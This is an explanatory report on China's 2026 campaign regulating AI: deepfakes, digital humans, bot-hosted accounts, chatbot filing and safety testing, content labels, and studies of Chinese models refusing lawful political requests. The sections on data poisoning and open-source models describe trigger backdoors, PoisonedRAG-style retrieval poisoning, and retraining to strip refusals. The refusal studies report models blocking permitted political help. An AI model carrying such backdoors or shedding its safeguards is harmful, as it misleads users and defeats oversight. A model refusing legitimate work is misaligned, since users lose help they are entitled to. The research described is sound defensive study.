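Companion apps must remind users that the character is software. Two other stage-two headings, on impersonation and on water armies, deal with people who hide their use of software so that the audience wrongly believes a particular person is speaking. For example, someone might make a film star appear to recommend a face cream, or have a program chat with strangers as if it were a young mother in Chengdu.

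Face swapping puts one person's face on another person's body in a picture or video. Voice cloning trains a model on recordings of someone until it can read any text aloud in that voice. A "digital human" (数字虚拟人) is a broader category. The CAC's draft rules of April 2026, as translated in CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), define it as a virtual figure that looks human and has features such as a voice, behaviour or a personality. A real person or a computer may control it, so a cartoon presenter that copies an actor's movements counts.

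A digital human does not have to imitate a real person. In June 2026, a development zone in Beijing gave an AI-powered virtual idol called Yuri a "Digital Artist Card" under a pilot scheme described in the Beijing Municipal Government's *Digital Humans Now Permitted for Commercial Shows* (2026).

### What the CAC objects to

In GMT8 Press's translation, the impersonation heading starts with people who swap faces or voices to pose as public figures, spread false statements and deceive the public, sometimes for profit. It also covers AI content that attacks, defames or denigrates others. (Fake official news comes under false information.)

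The CAC then lists "synthetic images, intimate photos, and videos with public figures without permission". The word "with" suggests that this covers pictures of a user posing beside a star or kissing one, as well as nudes. The September cases fit that reading. According to Xinhuanet, four accounts used face and voice swaps to show public figures in vulgar dances, hugs and kisses, and made money from the attention. The CAC didn't mention a false statement in any of the four cases.

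Private people get less explicit protection. A woman whose colleague makes a fake picture of her would have to rely on the wording about attacking and defaming others. Platforms told the CAC's campaign staff about larger libraries of faces and voiceprints for catching fakes, but these presumably cover actors and officials rather than private people, so she would probably have to find the picture herself.

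In stage one, the CAC lists digital humans that give medical or financial advice under illegal uses of AI. The translated sentence combines them with stolen likenesses, so it's unclear whether the CAC objects to all such advisers or only to unqualified ones. The second reading is more sensible. Huang Chunlin, a lawyer who wrote a guide to the draft rules for retailers, explains that a digital presenter doesn't change the rules of the industry it works in. By that reasoning, a bank could let a digital clerk explain its fees, but a digital human giving stock tips would need the same licence as a human broker. Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, likewise considers financial customer service a useful application and unauthorised diagnoses and stock picks a danger.

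### Consent, and what the top court said

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, makes consent the main test. Nobody may make, use or publish another person's likeness without permission unless the law provides an exception, and the code specifically forbids forging a likeness with information technology. It protects voices by reference to the same rules. A fake can infringe a person's rights even if it is flattering and deceives nobody.

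On 7 September 2026, five days after the CAC reported on stage two, the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on how judges should handle AI disputes. Chinese courts had sometimes reached different outcomes in such cases, according to Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. China Youth Daily reported the main points of Article 4:

- Anyone who uses AI to turn a person's name or likeness into a recognisable virtual figure, and then uses and publishes it without consent, infringes that person's rights.
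- The same goes for anyone who trains a model on a voice without consent and produces a recognisable imitation of its tone and manner.
- Making the figure or voice misbehave, or utter falsehoods that lower the person's standing, is a separate wrong against reputation.

A lot depends on what counts as "recognisable". People's Daily, in *AI换脸拟声、AI复活逝者，最高法划红线了！* (2026), describes an earlier case in which a well-known actor sued the makers and distributors of a microdrama whose AI-made character closely resembled him. The court rejected "technical coincidence" as an excuse and ordered a written apology and damages. That reasoning seems right for a famous face that viewers recognised at once, but it is harder to apply to an unknown person, because a model that generates thousands of faces will sometimes produce one that resembles somebody by accident.

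Someone whose fake nude is already circulating needs help before a court awards damages. Under Article 8 of the opinion, a victim can ask for an injunction by showing evidence of the abuse and of harm that would be hard to repair. The judge can then order the user to stop and the platform or AI company to act. This may help private people more than anything in the CAC's notice, although they still need to know where the picture is.

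The court also said judges will support claims for punitive damages if a seller uses a fake celebrity to defraud customers, CCTV News reported. Chinese consumer law sets these damages at three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan, so a customer who paid 60 yuan for the face cream could claim 500 yuan (about $75) on top of a refund. The celebrity has a separate claim for the unauthorized use of their likeness.

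### The draft rules on digital humans

The CAC published its draft on 3 April 2026 and took comments until 6 May. The rules were still a draft on 5 August, when Chen Bing urged the government to put them into effect soon, and the CAC doesn't seem to have issued a final version since.

Article 7 of the draft requires "separate consent" before anyone uses sensitive personal information, such as facial features, to build a digital human. A general clause in an app's terms of service wouldn't be enough. The deep synthesis rules of 2023 already require companies that offer face or voice editing to remind users to get separate consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit, so the delay leaves a smaller gap than one might expect.

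The draft would set out responsibility in more detail, dividing duties among the firms that supply the technology, those that offer the service, those that use it and the platforms that carry the result. Chen Bing reads it as placing final responsibility on whoever actually controls the digital human. Under that reading, a shop could not blame its software supplier for what its digital presenter promised. The draft would also ban using digital humans to get past biometric identity checks, as The Next Web noted. The largest fine would be 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

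In a criticism published by CTILS, a lawyer said the draft imposes broadly similar duties on very different parties. A large livestreaming company and someone who makes a digital figure for a personal art project should probably not need the same monitoring systems.

### A parody, a memorial and a licensed presenter

Suppose a comedian makes a video of a property tycoon singing, in his cloned voice, about the flats his company never finished, with the word "parody" on screen throughout. Nobody is deceived, but the CAC's wording on attacking or denigrating others doesn't require deception. The tycoon would also have a claim under the Civil Code because he never consented. His claim for damage to his reputation would be weaker if the flats really are unfinished.

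The code has exceptions for news reporting, teaching and acts in the public interest, and the comedian could try to invoke the last. It has no exception specifically for satire, and neither CCTV News nor China Youth Daily mentions one in the court's opinion. A human impressionist would be safer, because the opinion's passage on voices concerns recordings used to train a model.

The best argument for a strict rule is that jokes lose their context when people repost them. The burning SUV on Douyin carried a label, but people elsewhere still shared it as a real fire. A realistic fake speech by a minister could do more damage in the same way. But powerful people will seldom consent to being mocked, so a rule based only on consent would let them block parody. An exception for parody that is still obvious when someone copies the clip would avoid most of the danger.

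"Resurrecting" the dead raises a different consent problem, because few people leave instructions about how their likeness may be used after they die. The CAC objects to "improper" resurrection but doesn't define it. The Next Web took the same phrase in the 2025 campaign to mean using dead people's likenesses without consent. Under Article 994 of the Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents may sue over harm to that person's name, likeness or reputation. Other close relatives may sue only if none of these is alive. The top court confirmed that this applies to digital figures.

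A family that agrees to make a video of a dead grandmother wishing everyone a happy new year has little to fear. The draft rules apply to services offered to the public, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*, so they probably don't cover a family watching the video at home. The company that makes the video could still be covered.

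Consent is harder to settle if the dead woman's son wants the video and her daughter can't bear it. The published parts of the opinion don't explain whether one child can authorise what the other opposes. Strangers have a much weaker case, and affection for the dead person doesn't replace the family's permission. In 2024, fans made AI videos of the singer Qiao Renliang, who had died in 2016, and his father asked them to stop because the videos reopened the family's wounds.

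When a presenter licenses a digital double, the scope of the presenter's consent may be unclear. Huang warns that an ordinary endorsement contract doesn't let a company build and run a copy of the person. The contract should specify which products the double may sell, on which channels and for how long, and whether the company may retrain it. A Beijing court took a similar view in 2024, when it awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan over an AI version of her voice. The company that owned her recordings had licensed them to a software firm, but owning the recordings didn't give it the right to permit a clone of her voice.

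Huang also points out that people can withdraw consent to the use of their personal information, while a company that has paid for a digital double wants to keep it. A contract can't fully remove this conflict. Retailers sometimes make digital doubles of their own employees, who may not feel free to refuse.

Even a fully valid licence to use a presenter's likeness protects only the presenter. Viewers may still wrongly believe that the presenter is live, trying on a coat and answering questions, so the draft would require the words "digital human" to stay on screen.

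### How hosted accounts work

An AI-hosted account may deceive its audience without impersonating anyone. China Daily described water armies as people paid to post comments, but AI now lets one operator do much of that work.

The operator registers accounts in bulk or buys them, and the hosting software posts regularly from each one and answers comments, which makes the account look as if a person runs it. "Group control" software lets the operator direct many accounts from one place. The CAC's list also includes bots that inflate traffic, manipulate reviews and create false trending topics.

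Fake activity works because platforms use early reactions to predict what people will like. If 300 linked accounts like and discuss a post within ten minutes, the platform may show it to real users, whose genuine reactions can then spread it further. Older bots were often easy to spot because they posted the same sentence everywhere. A language model can write 300 different comments and argue with anyone who replies, so the "homogeneous content" that the CAC complains about will probably become a less useful sign of fake activity.

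The three accounts that the CAC named in September had promoted hosting software and imitated real people in posts and comments, according to Xinhuanet. They were fairly modest examples, since the CAC didn't accuse them of faking public opinion. They may mainly have been selling the software, much as other sellers teach people to earn money from bulk content.

Xiaohongshu, an app where people share shopping and travel tips, blocked and locked about 130,000 AI-hosted accounts, Zhejiang Daily reported in August 2026. It acted after noticing that people were using AI tools to assemble posts in bulk and publish them automatically. The CAC reported only about 49,000 accounts in September for all platforms and all kinds of abuse, so it must have been counting differently. The newspaper doesn't explain how Xiaohongshu identified the accounts or how many owners objected, so it's hard to judge how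 many were harmless.

### The Hangzhou ruling

Real people can also publish invented experiences from their own accounts. Chinese users call a post that makes others want a product a "grass-planting note" (种草笔记). These posts appeal to readers because the writer seems to be an ordinary customer. The two companies that lost the Hangzhou appeal over fake reviews had offered a tool advertised as able to generate popular notes for one social platform with a single click.

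Zhejiang Daily called this the first unfair competition case of its kind in China. The companies had to pay 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) between them, which isn't much of a deterrent if such a tool sells well. Readers who bought products because of the notes received nothing from the judgment.

Any general chatbot can write a fake review if someone asks for one, but the two companies had built and advertised a product for that purpose, which is a good reason to treat them differently. A tool that turned a customer's own notes into a readable review would be harder to condemn, because the review would describe a real experience.

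### When scheduling becomes deception

A baker who writes seven posts on Sunday and schedules them through the week deceives nobody. It hardly matters if AI drafts them, as long as she reads them and they are true. She can probably also let software answer questions about opening hours, since customers want the right time and don't much care whether a person replies.

The baker's software deceives readers when it replies, "I had one for breakfast and it was delicious," because no one ate the bread. If she also runs 20 accounts that pose as satisfied customers and praise her bread, she has a small water army, and it would be just as dishonest if she typed every word herself. The test is whether readers rely on something false about the people behind the posts, such as that somebody tasted the bread or that 20 strangers agree about it.

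The CAC comes close to this when it objects to accounts that imitate people, but it sets no minimum number of accounts and makes no exception for software that identifies itself. Platforms also have a practical reason to use a cruder test. They can measure how often an account posts and how many accounts share a device, but they can't tell whether a reviewer has eaten the bread. A rule against automation alone would miss paid human reviewers and could affect useful accounts, such as those that automatically report earthquakes within minutes.

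## What AI providers must do: filing, filtering and training data

The software behind a hosted account usually gets its text from an online language model. Stage one of the campaign dealt with the companies that provide these models. China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a separate rule for each technology or risk. The main rule for chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The CAC and six other agencies issued it in July 2023, and it took effect that August.

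The measures apply to services that generate text, pictures, sound or video for the public in mainland China, but not to companies that use a model only for research or for their own staff.

### Who files and who registers

Article 17 of the measures requires a company that wants to launch a chatbot using a model it trained itself to complete a safety assessment and a filing if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", as Pan and Xu translate it in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). The phrase seems to be written for social networks, but almost any chatbot open to the public could fit that description.

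The company applies to the provincial internet office, which passes the application to the CAC in Beijing. If the CAC accepts it, the service gets a number on a public list. The Guangzhou city government's guide describes a separate filing for algorithms, due within ten working days of a service's launch. Both are called 备案 in Chinese, so an English report that a company has "filed" could mean either.

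In practice, a public chatbot needs a filing number before it opens, so 备案 ("filing") works much like a licence, although the term suggests that the company merely informs the authorities. Pan and Xu write that the government must approve every Chinese language model before release. That is roughly right for public chatbots but too broad overall, because research and internal use are exempt.

Suppose another company builds a travel assistant that sends each question to the Guangzhou company's model and displays the reply. The second company only has to register (登记) with its local internet office, because the underlying model has already been through the assessment. An app that relies on a foreign model with no Chinese filing can't use this route.

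Both companies must then show users which model they use and its filing or registration number, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) repeats this duty. Suspicious users can check these details, though probably few people look.

### The safety assessment

The current national standard for the assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but a company that wants a filing has little reason to ignore it. It lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongs, violations of individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in fields where accuracy is critical. The group on socialist values includes subversion and separatism, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography.

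The company compiles its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It also needs at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The assessors then draw samples from these banks and from the training data.

| What the assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
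| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |

A company could pass the refusal test with a model that refused everything if there were no test on questions the model should answer. The questions in that test must cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects, so a model that refuses all political questions should fail. To pass, it has to give political answers that the assessors find acceptable, and answers close to the official position are the safest.

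A company that writes its own test questions could make them easy. The regulator partly addresses this by also testing models itself. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account of CAC teams that audited models with "a strong focus" on appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions.

### What happens to an unfiled service

For penalties, the measures refer mainly to older laws such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. In the 2025 campaign, according to The Next Web, the Shanghai internet office penalized three AI apps that had skipped the procedure. The Zhejiang office ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not been through a safety assessment.

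Huawei's app store added a special check on filings and labels during stage one in 2026, Xinhuanet reported. Checks like this may be more effective than occasional penalties, because an unfiled app will struggle to find users if it can't get into the main stores. However, they don't cover services that run on ordinary websites.

### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, the latest date with published figures, 1,245 services had filed and 955 apps or functions had registered. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025. TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for June, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for August. The April totals below are the June totals minus the additions in May and June.

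| Date | Filed | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026, campaign begins | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026, campaign ends | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies filed about 30 services a month from January to April and about 60 a month in May and June. This doubling at the start of the campaign suggests that the campaign pushed some latecomers to file, although the Spring Festival may also have slowed filings in the early months. Registrations fit this explanation less well, because they rose from 34 a month in May and June to 67 in July and August, and then to 112 in September and October, after the campaign had ended. Cheap access to good models probably explains much of that growth.

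The totals are cumulative, so they may include services that have since closed. They also don't show what share of Chinese AI services complies, because nobody has published a count of those that should have filed and didn't.

### What the filters must catch

A chatbot provider can use software to check a user's message before it reaches the model, train the model to decline forbidden requests, and use another program to check the answer before the user sees it. In GMT8 Press's translation, the April notice lists faults in all three layers, from the underlying model's lack of safety abilities to weak review of its output. It also covers harmless answers that link to banned material.

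The companies that the CAC praised in July were working on different safeguards. Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking and its matching of content against digital fingerprints, short codes computed from known banned files. Zhipu had built a model that reviews text and other media and rechecks conversations in which the user's intention changes over several turns. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, was blocking requests to write viruses and phishing software.

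AI providers' filters cover political content as well as crime and fraud. Article 4 of the 2023 measures requires AI services to uphold core socialist values and prohibits, among other things, "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system". It also bans harming the nation's image, which an accurate answer can do. In its account of the 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the CAC credited the security company 360 and another firm with blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content" more accurately.

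Outsiders can't easily separate the two purposes. A user who is refused usually can't tell whether the filter flagged the question as fraud or as dissent, and the July statement doesn't specify how much of the new filtering was political.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

In 2023 and 2025, Pan and Xu asked nine models, four Chinese and five American, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, for a total of 14,500 answers per model in each language.

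When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%. The Chinese models also tended to give more answers that missed every key fact. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Censored training data could explain some of this, because a model can't describe an event that its sources omit. But if that were the whole explanation, the Chinese models should have done much better in English. They refused less often in English, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions. However, three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and today's models may behave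 differently.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 topics. They varied whether the user wanted to express an opinion or organise other people, and whether the user supported or opposed the government. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

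In English, the four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of the identical requests set abroad. General caution about politics can't explain this difference. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, against 42% of requests that only criticised it. This resembles political scientists' findings that Chinese social media censorship tolerates a good deal of complaint but tries to stop people from acting together. The models were still stricter than that pattern would predict, since they refused so much plain criticism. Mistaking criticism for mobilisation doesn't explain these refusals. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests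 instead, three of the four correctly labelled about 95% of such criticism as not mobilising anyone.

In Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models more often avoided a request without openly refusing it. Such evasions made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. A difference between the languages remains even when evasions are counted as refusals.

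Not every refusal is censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which compared refusals across languages, noted that a model may decline a question about a politician because it has no information about the person. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) suggests removing the politics from a request to see whether refusals fall. Although no Chinese regulator had told them to refuse, the American models in the study by Liu and colleagues failed a similar test, more mildly. They refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad.

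That last result makes it harder to attribute all the refusals to the 2023 measures. Both teams say they haven't shown that regulation caused the refusals. Regulation remains the most plausible main cause for the Chinese models, given what Article 4 requires and how the CAC audits them.

### Lawful, clean and plentiful data

The April notice sets three partly conflicting requirements for training data. Companies must have the right to use the material, screen out banned content, and have enough good text on enough subjects.

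The 2023 measures already required lawful sources, respect for intellectual property, and consent or another legal basis for using personal information. The notice targets the unauthorized use of text, images, audio and video. A strict reading would cause problems for almost every developer, because large models are trained on enormous numbers of web pages whose authors never gave permission, and Chinese copyright law has no explicit exception for training. The notice doesn't specify whether a company needs a licence for each page.

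Under the standard, a company should sample a source before collecting from it, and should not use it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or undesirable. Xinhuanet reports that DeepSeek has added software that looks for anomalies during data collection and preparation. In its reporting on the 2025 campaign, the CAC wrote that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable sources.

The standard calls for several sources in each language and a sensible mix of Chinese and foreign material. It sets no minimum amount, so it's still unclear when a company's data would fall short. The measures themselves only require companies to take effective steps to improve the data's quality, accuracy and diversity.

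Heavy political screening reduces the coverage of training data. A company that drops every source with much banned material will lose accurate reporting on protests and dissidents, and a good deal of unrelated material from the same sites. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), the draft rules for AI companions went further and required providers to use data sets that conform to core socialist values and embody traditional Chinese culture.

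The state's influence on data also reaches models that the CAC doesn't regulate. Waight and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese state-coordinated media in training data can affect the answers of foreign models. Osmonbekov reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026) that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. An American company that wants its model to write good Chinese has to train it on Chinese text, much of which censors have shaped.

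### Data poisoning

In an article published by Huanqiu, China's Ministry of State Security described data poisoning as injecting malicious data, disguised as normal samples, into a model's training data. The ministry also classed fake product reviews written for AI search as data poisoning, but learning from data and retrieving web pages are different processes that need different defences.

Training on tampered data changes a model's internal numbers, called weights. Deleting the original document afterwards doesn't reverse the change, and the developer may have to retrain the model. A planted web page doesn't change the model. Instead, a chatbot with web search finds the page when a user asks a question and repeats what it says. The false answer usually disappears once the page is gone or the search engine stops showing it.

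In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained models of several sizes on data that included a few harmful documents. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. About 250 documents were enough for every size tested, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and a subtler attack on a much larger commercial model could be harder.

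The sampling rules in the national standard would almost never catch such poisoning. If a company has 250 million documents and 250 are poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 0.4% chance of containing any. Software that screens a tenth of the data would scan about 25 of them, but it looks for banned content, and a poisoned document may contain none. The pass marks measure how clean the data is on average, so a search for anomalies, like DeepSeek's, is better suited to finding a rare and deliberate fault.

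*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) showed that planting five texts per question in a research retrieval database of millions could make a model give a chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. On the open web, a planted page also has to rank well in search results, and other pages may contradict it.

The ministry also warned about people who alter a model directly, through further training, plug-ins or interfaces. The altered model behaves normally until it receives a particular keyword, then gives a preset answer.

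### When GEO is marketing and when it is deception

Writing web pages so that AI systems cite them can be honest. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari et al., 2024), which named the practice, tested several ways of rewriting pages on 10,000 search queries. Adding quotations, statistics and references, which a good editor might also recommend for human readers, raised a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%, while stuffing it with keywords did little.

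A humidifier maker that publishes its own noise measurements in a clear table helps both the chatbot and the buyer. Inventing the measurements would be lying, which ordinary advertising law already forbids. The case is harder if the firm pays for 300 favourable reviews from accounts that look like unconnected customers. Even if every review is accurate, the chatbot presents one advertiser's claims as wide agreement.

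Much of the deceptive trade takes this form. A Chinese newsletter article, *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, describes how brands hire GEO firms, which write articles in bulk with AI and human help and distribute them through many social media accounts. Repetition does make a claim look better supported, but the article's argument that models trust whatever they see most often is too simple, since search systems also weigh a site's reputation.

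In March 2026, reports exposed Chinese marketing firms that sold generative engine optimization (GEO) and had got language models to recommend poor and even fictitious products, according to OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), a machine-written summary. The summary calls this poisoning of training data. It seems at least as likely that the models retrieved the misleading content when answering, because a client who wants sales this month can't wait for a developer to train a new model. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China*, also machine-written, treats misleading GEO as false advertising and unfair competition, and reports that the China Advertising Association was working on standards.

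The CAC's notice covers marketing with GEO only when it is "malicious", and doesn't define the term. A workable test would be whether the content is false or hides who paid for it. The notice also covers people who use shopping sites to sell poisoning tools and lessons. These sellers are easier to find than their customers.

AI services also have to cross-check their sources, link to them and warn users of risks. Links are easy to add and let a careful user see that a recommendation came from an unknown blog. Cross-checking works only if the sources are independent. Five planted reviews will agree with each other, so a chatbot also needs to check who published them and when.

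### Open-source communities

Developers share models and data sets on sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope, where anyone can download them. The last heading of stage one criticizes these sites for weak identity checks, for having no effective review or emergency response for uploads, and for acting too slowly on "high-risk" data sets and models, a term it doesn't define. The CAC reported removing only nine data sets in stage one.

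Reviewing a data set is fairly straightforward, because software can search it for banned text or stolen personal details. A model is harder to review, because it is a file of billions of numbers and a reviewer has to run it to learn what it does. If someone has hidden a trigger in it, as the Ministry of State Security fears, ordinary test questions will not reveal it.

Courts can also hold a platform responsible for what its users share. In 2024, a court in Hangzhou ordered an AI platform to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,500) after users shared small add-on models that drew the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The platform hadn't made the pictures, but it could have noticed and acted.

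These measures don't affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The site can delete the model's page, but downloaded copies still work offline, and their owners can upload them to foreign sites or train them further. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. People can use much the same method to remove a model's refusal to write malicious software, and regulators cannot restore that refusal in the altered copies.

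Liu and colleagues point out that a filter on a company's servers affects only that company's service, while a restriction in a model's weights is copied along with the model. A university abroad that downloads a Chinese model may therefore get some of its political refusals, but not the keyword filter that the model's users in China face.

The CAC keeps some control over how people use copies of a model, because anyone who runs a public chatbot on one in mainland China still has to file. This requirement works much better for controlling start-ups with customers than fraudsters who run a copy on a laptop.

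## Labels on AI-generated content

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, are meant to show whether an AI program made a piece of content, and which one. A filing number identifies a chatbot, but someone watching a clip on Douyin usually doesn't have this information. The rules require both a label that people can see or hear and one embedded in the file's data that software can read.

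The CAC issued the rules in March 2025 with the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a machine translation of the official notice. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has a better English text, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

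The technical details are in a separate national standard, GB 45438-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). According to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeking*, the prefix "GB" marks a mandatory standard, which has almost the force of law, and "GB/T" a recommended one. The standard for testing chatbots is a GB/T standard, so companies formally have more choice over their test questions than over the size of their labels.

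### One video, from generator to viewer

In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted a video of his "new Maybach", an AI-generated car. People congratulated him and "old friends" phoned to ask for loans, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). The clip had no label because the labelling rules took effect a month later.

If Wang made the video today, the generator would have to put a visible label in a corner or along an edge of the opening picture. The label must include "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, plus "generated" or "synthesised". Its characters must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a phone video 1,080 pixels wide. It has to stay on screen for only two seconds, so viewers who miss the opening may not see it. The draft rules on digital humans would require a label throughout the video. For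 sound recordings, the standard allows either a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI" (short-long, short-short), which few listeners are likely to recognise.

The generator also writes an entry called "AIGC" into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the video. The entry has seven fields:

- one for how certain it is that AI made the content;
- two for the company that generated it and that company's number for the item;
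- two for the platform that distributes it and the platform's own number;
- two reserved fields, which can hold a digital signature or other security information.

The embedded label has no field for Wang's name, but the two companies can presumably find his accounts from their item numbers, which is how the label helps investigators. The rules also encourage companies to add an invisible watermark to the picture itself, but don't require it.

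When Wang uploads the file, the platform has to look for this entry. What it tells viewers depends on what it finds.

| What the platform finds | Notice beside the video | Value in the file |
|---|---|---|
| An embedded label confirming AI origin | AI-generated | 1 |
| No embedded label, but the user declares AI use | Possibly AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected AI-generated | 3 |
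| Nothing | None | None |

The platform then adds its own name and item number to the file, so that the next platform can read them.

When a user says that their content is AI-generated, the label says only that it is "possibly" so. The platform can't check the user's claim, and people sometimes have reasons to pass off real footage as fake. The rules prohibit forging labels as well as concealing them.

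Wang could also ask the company that runs the generator for a copy without the visible label. The company may provide one if its user agreement makes clear that he must label the video himself, and it must keep a record for at least six months. This exception doesn't cover the embedded label, so a platform should still recognise the file as AI-generated.

### What the campaign treated as a breach

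In GMT8 Press's translation of the April 2026 notice, the CAC lists missing labels and labels with the wrong size, position or transparency. The standard sets a number for size and a clear rule for position, but it has no figure for transparency and requires only that the lettering be legible. People could therefore disagree about whether a pale grey label over a bright sky complies.

The CAC also objects to services that leave out the embedded label, platforms that don't recognise each other's labels, and platforms that can't identify AI content effectively. The last objection is hard to apply. The rules specify what a platform should do once it has detected traces of AI, but they don't set a minimum detection rate, so a platform that misses a tenth of AI videos can't tell whether it is in breach.

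The remaining targets are people who remove labels for others or teach them how to do it. Xinhua reporters found these services openly advertised on shopping sites and social media for 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) to several thousand yuan. The 2025 rules already banned "malicious" removal and the supply of tools for it. Shen Yulin, of the Gansu provincial computing centre, told Xinhua that platforms differ in their standards and detection abilities, so content that one platform would label can go unlabelled on another.

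The rules set no fines and refer to other laws for penalties. Experts quoted by Xinhua wanted those penalties made clearer. Before the campaign, the authorities summoned app operators and removed some apps from stores, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025). They also penalised 13,421 accounts and removed over 543,000 items in February 2026, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). The February cases included invented incidents and impersonation, so many of the accounts would have been penalised even if they had labelled their content correctly.

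On 28 April, two days before it announced the campaign, the CAC punished three services for labelling failures. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) names them as the video editor CapCut, the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Dreamina AI. All three belong to ByteDance, which also owns Douyin. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that the measures included official inquiries, orders to fix the problem and warnings, and that regulators also penalised the individuals responsible. When the campaign ended in September, the CAC credited Doubao, Qwen and other chatbots with better labelling but gave no separate count of labelling breaches.

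### Origin, truth and quality

A correct label shows where content came from, but it is not evidence that the content is false or bad. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a medical review, also distinguishes origin labels from accuracy warnings. Readers can easily confuse the two, especially when the authorities promote labels as a remedy for misinformation.

The text of the Chinese rules has no exception for AI-generated work that a person has checked. If a reporter has a chatbot draft a flood report from the official river levels, checks every number and publishes it, the reporter should still declare it as AI-generated, even though the report is true. It's also unclear how much help from a chatbot turns a reporter's article into AI content. Many writers now use chatbots to tidy a few sentences.

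The livestreamer in Jilin who told viewers a false story about five missing anglers used no AI, so no reading of the rules would have required a label. Most of the flood rumours in the July 2026 police list were also made without AI. If viewers learn to treat labels as a warning, they may trust unlabelled posts too much.

Lightly edited photographs are the hardest case. The standard lists typical uses for visible labels, which cover services that may confuse the public, including those that generate content or "significantly" alter it. Using AI to brighten a wedding photograph wouldn't mislead the guests and probably isn't a significant alteration, but removing a person from the photograph might be.

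The embedded label makes this harder. China's older rules on deep synthesis require an embedded mark on content that a service generates or edits, and they do not limit this to content edited "significantly". So if the photographer's editing app writes the value 1 into the file, a platform that follows the rules literally will label a real wedding photo as AI-generated. The three values record how certain the AI origin is, and the standard has no field for how much of the picture AI changed.

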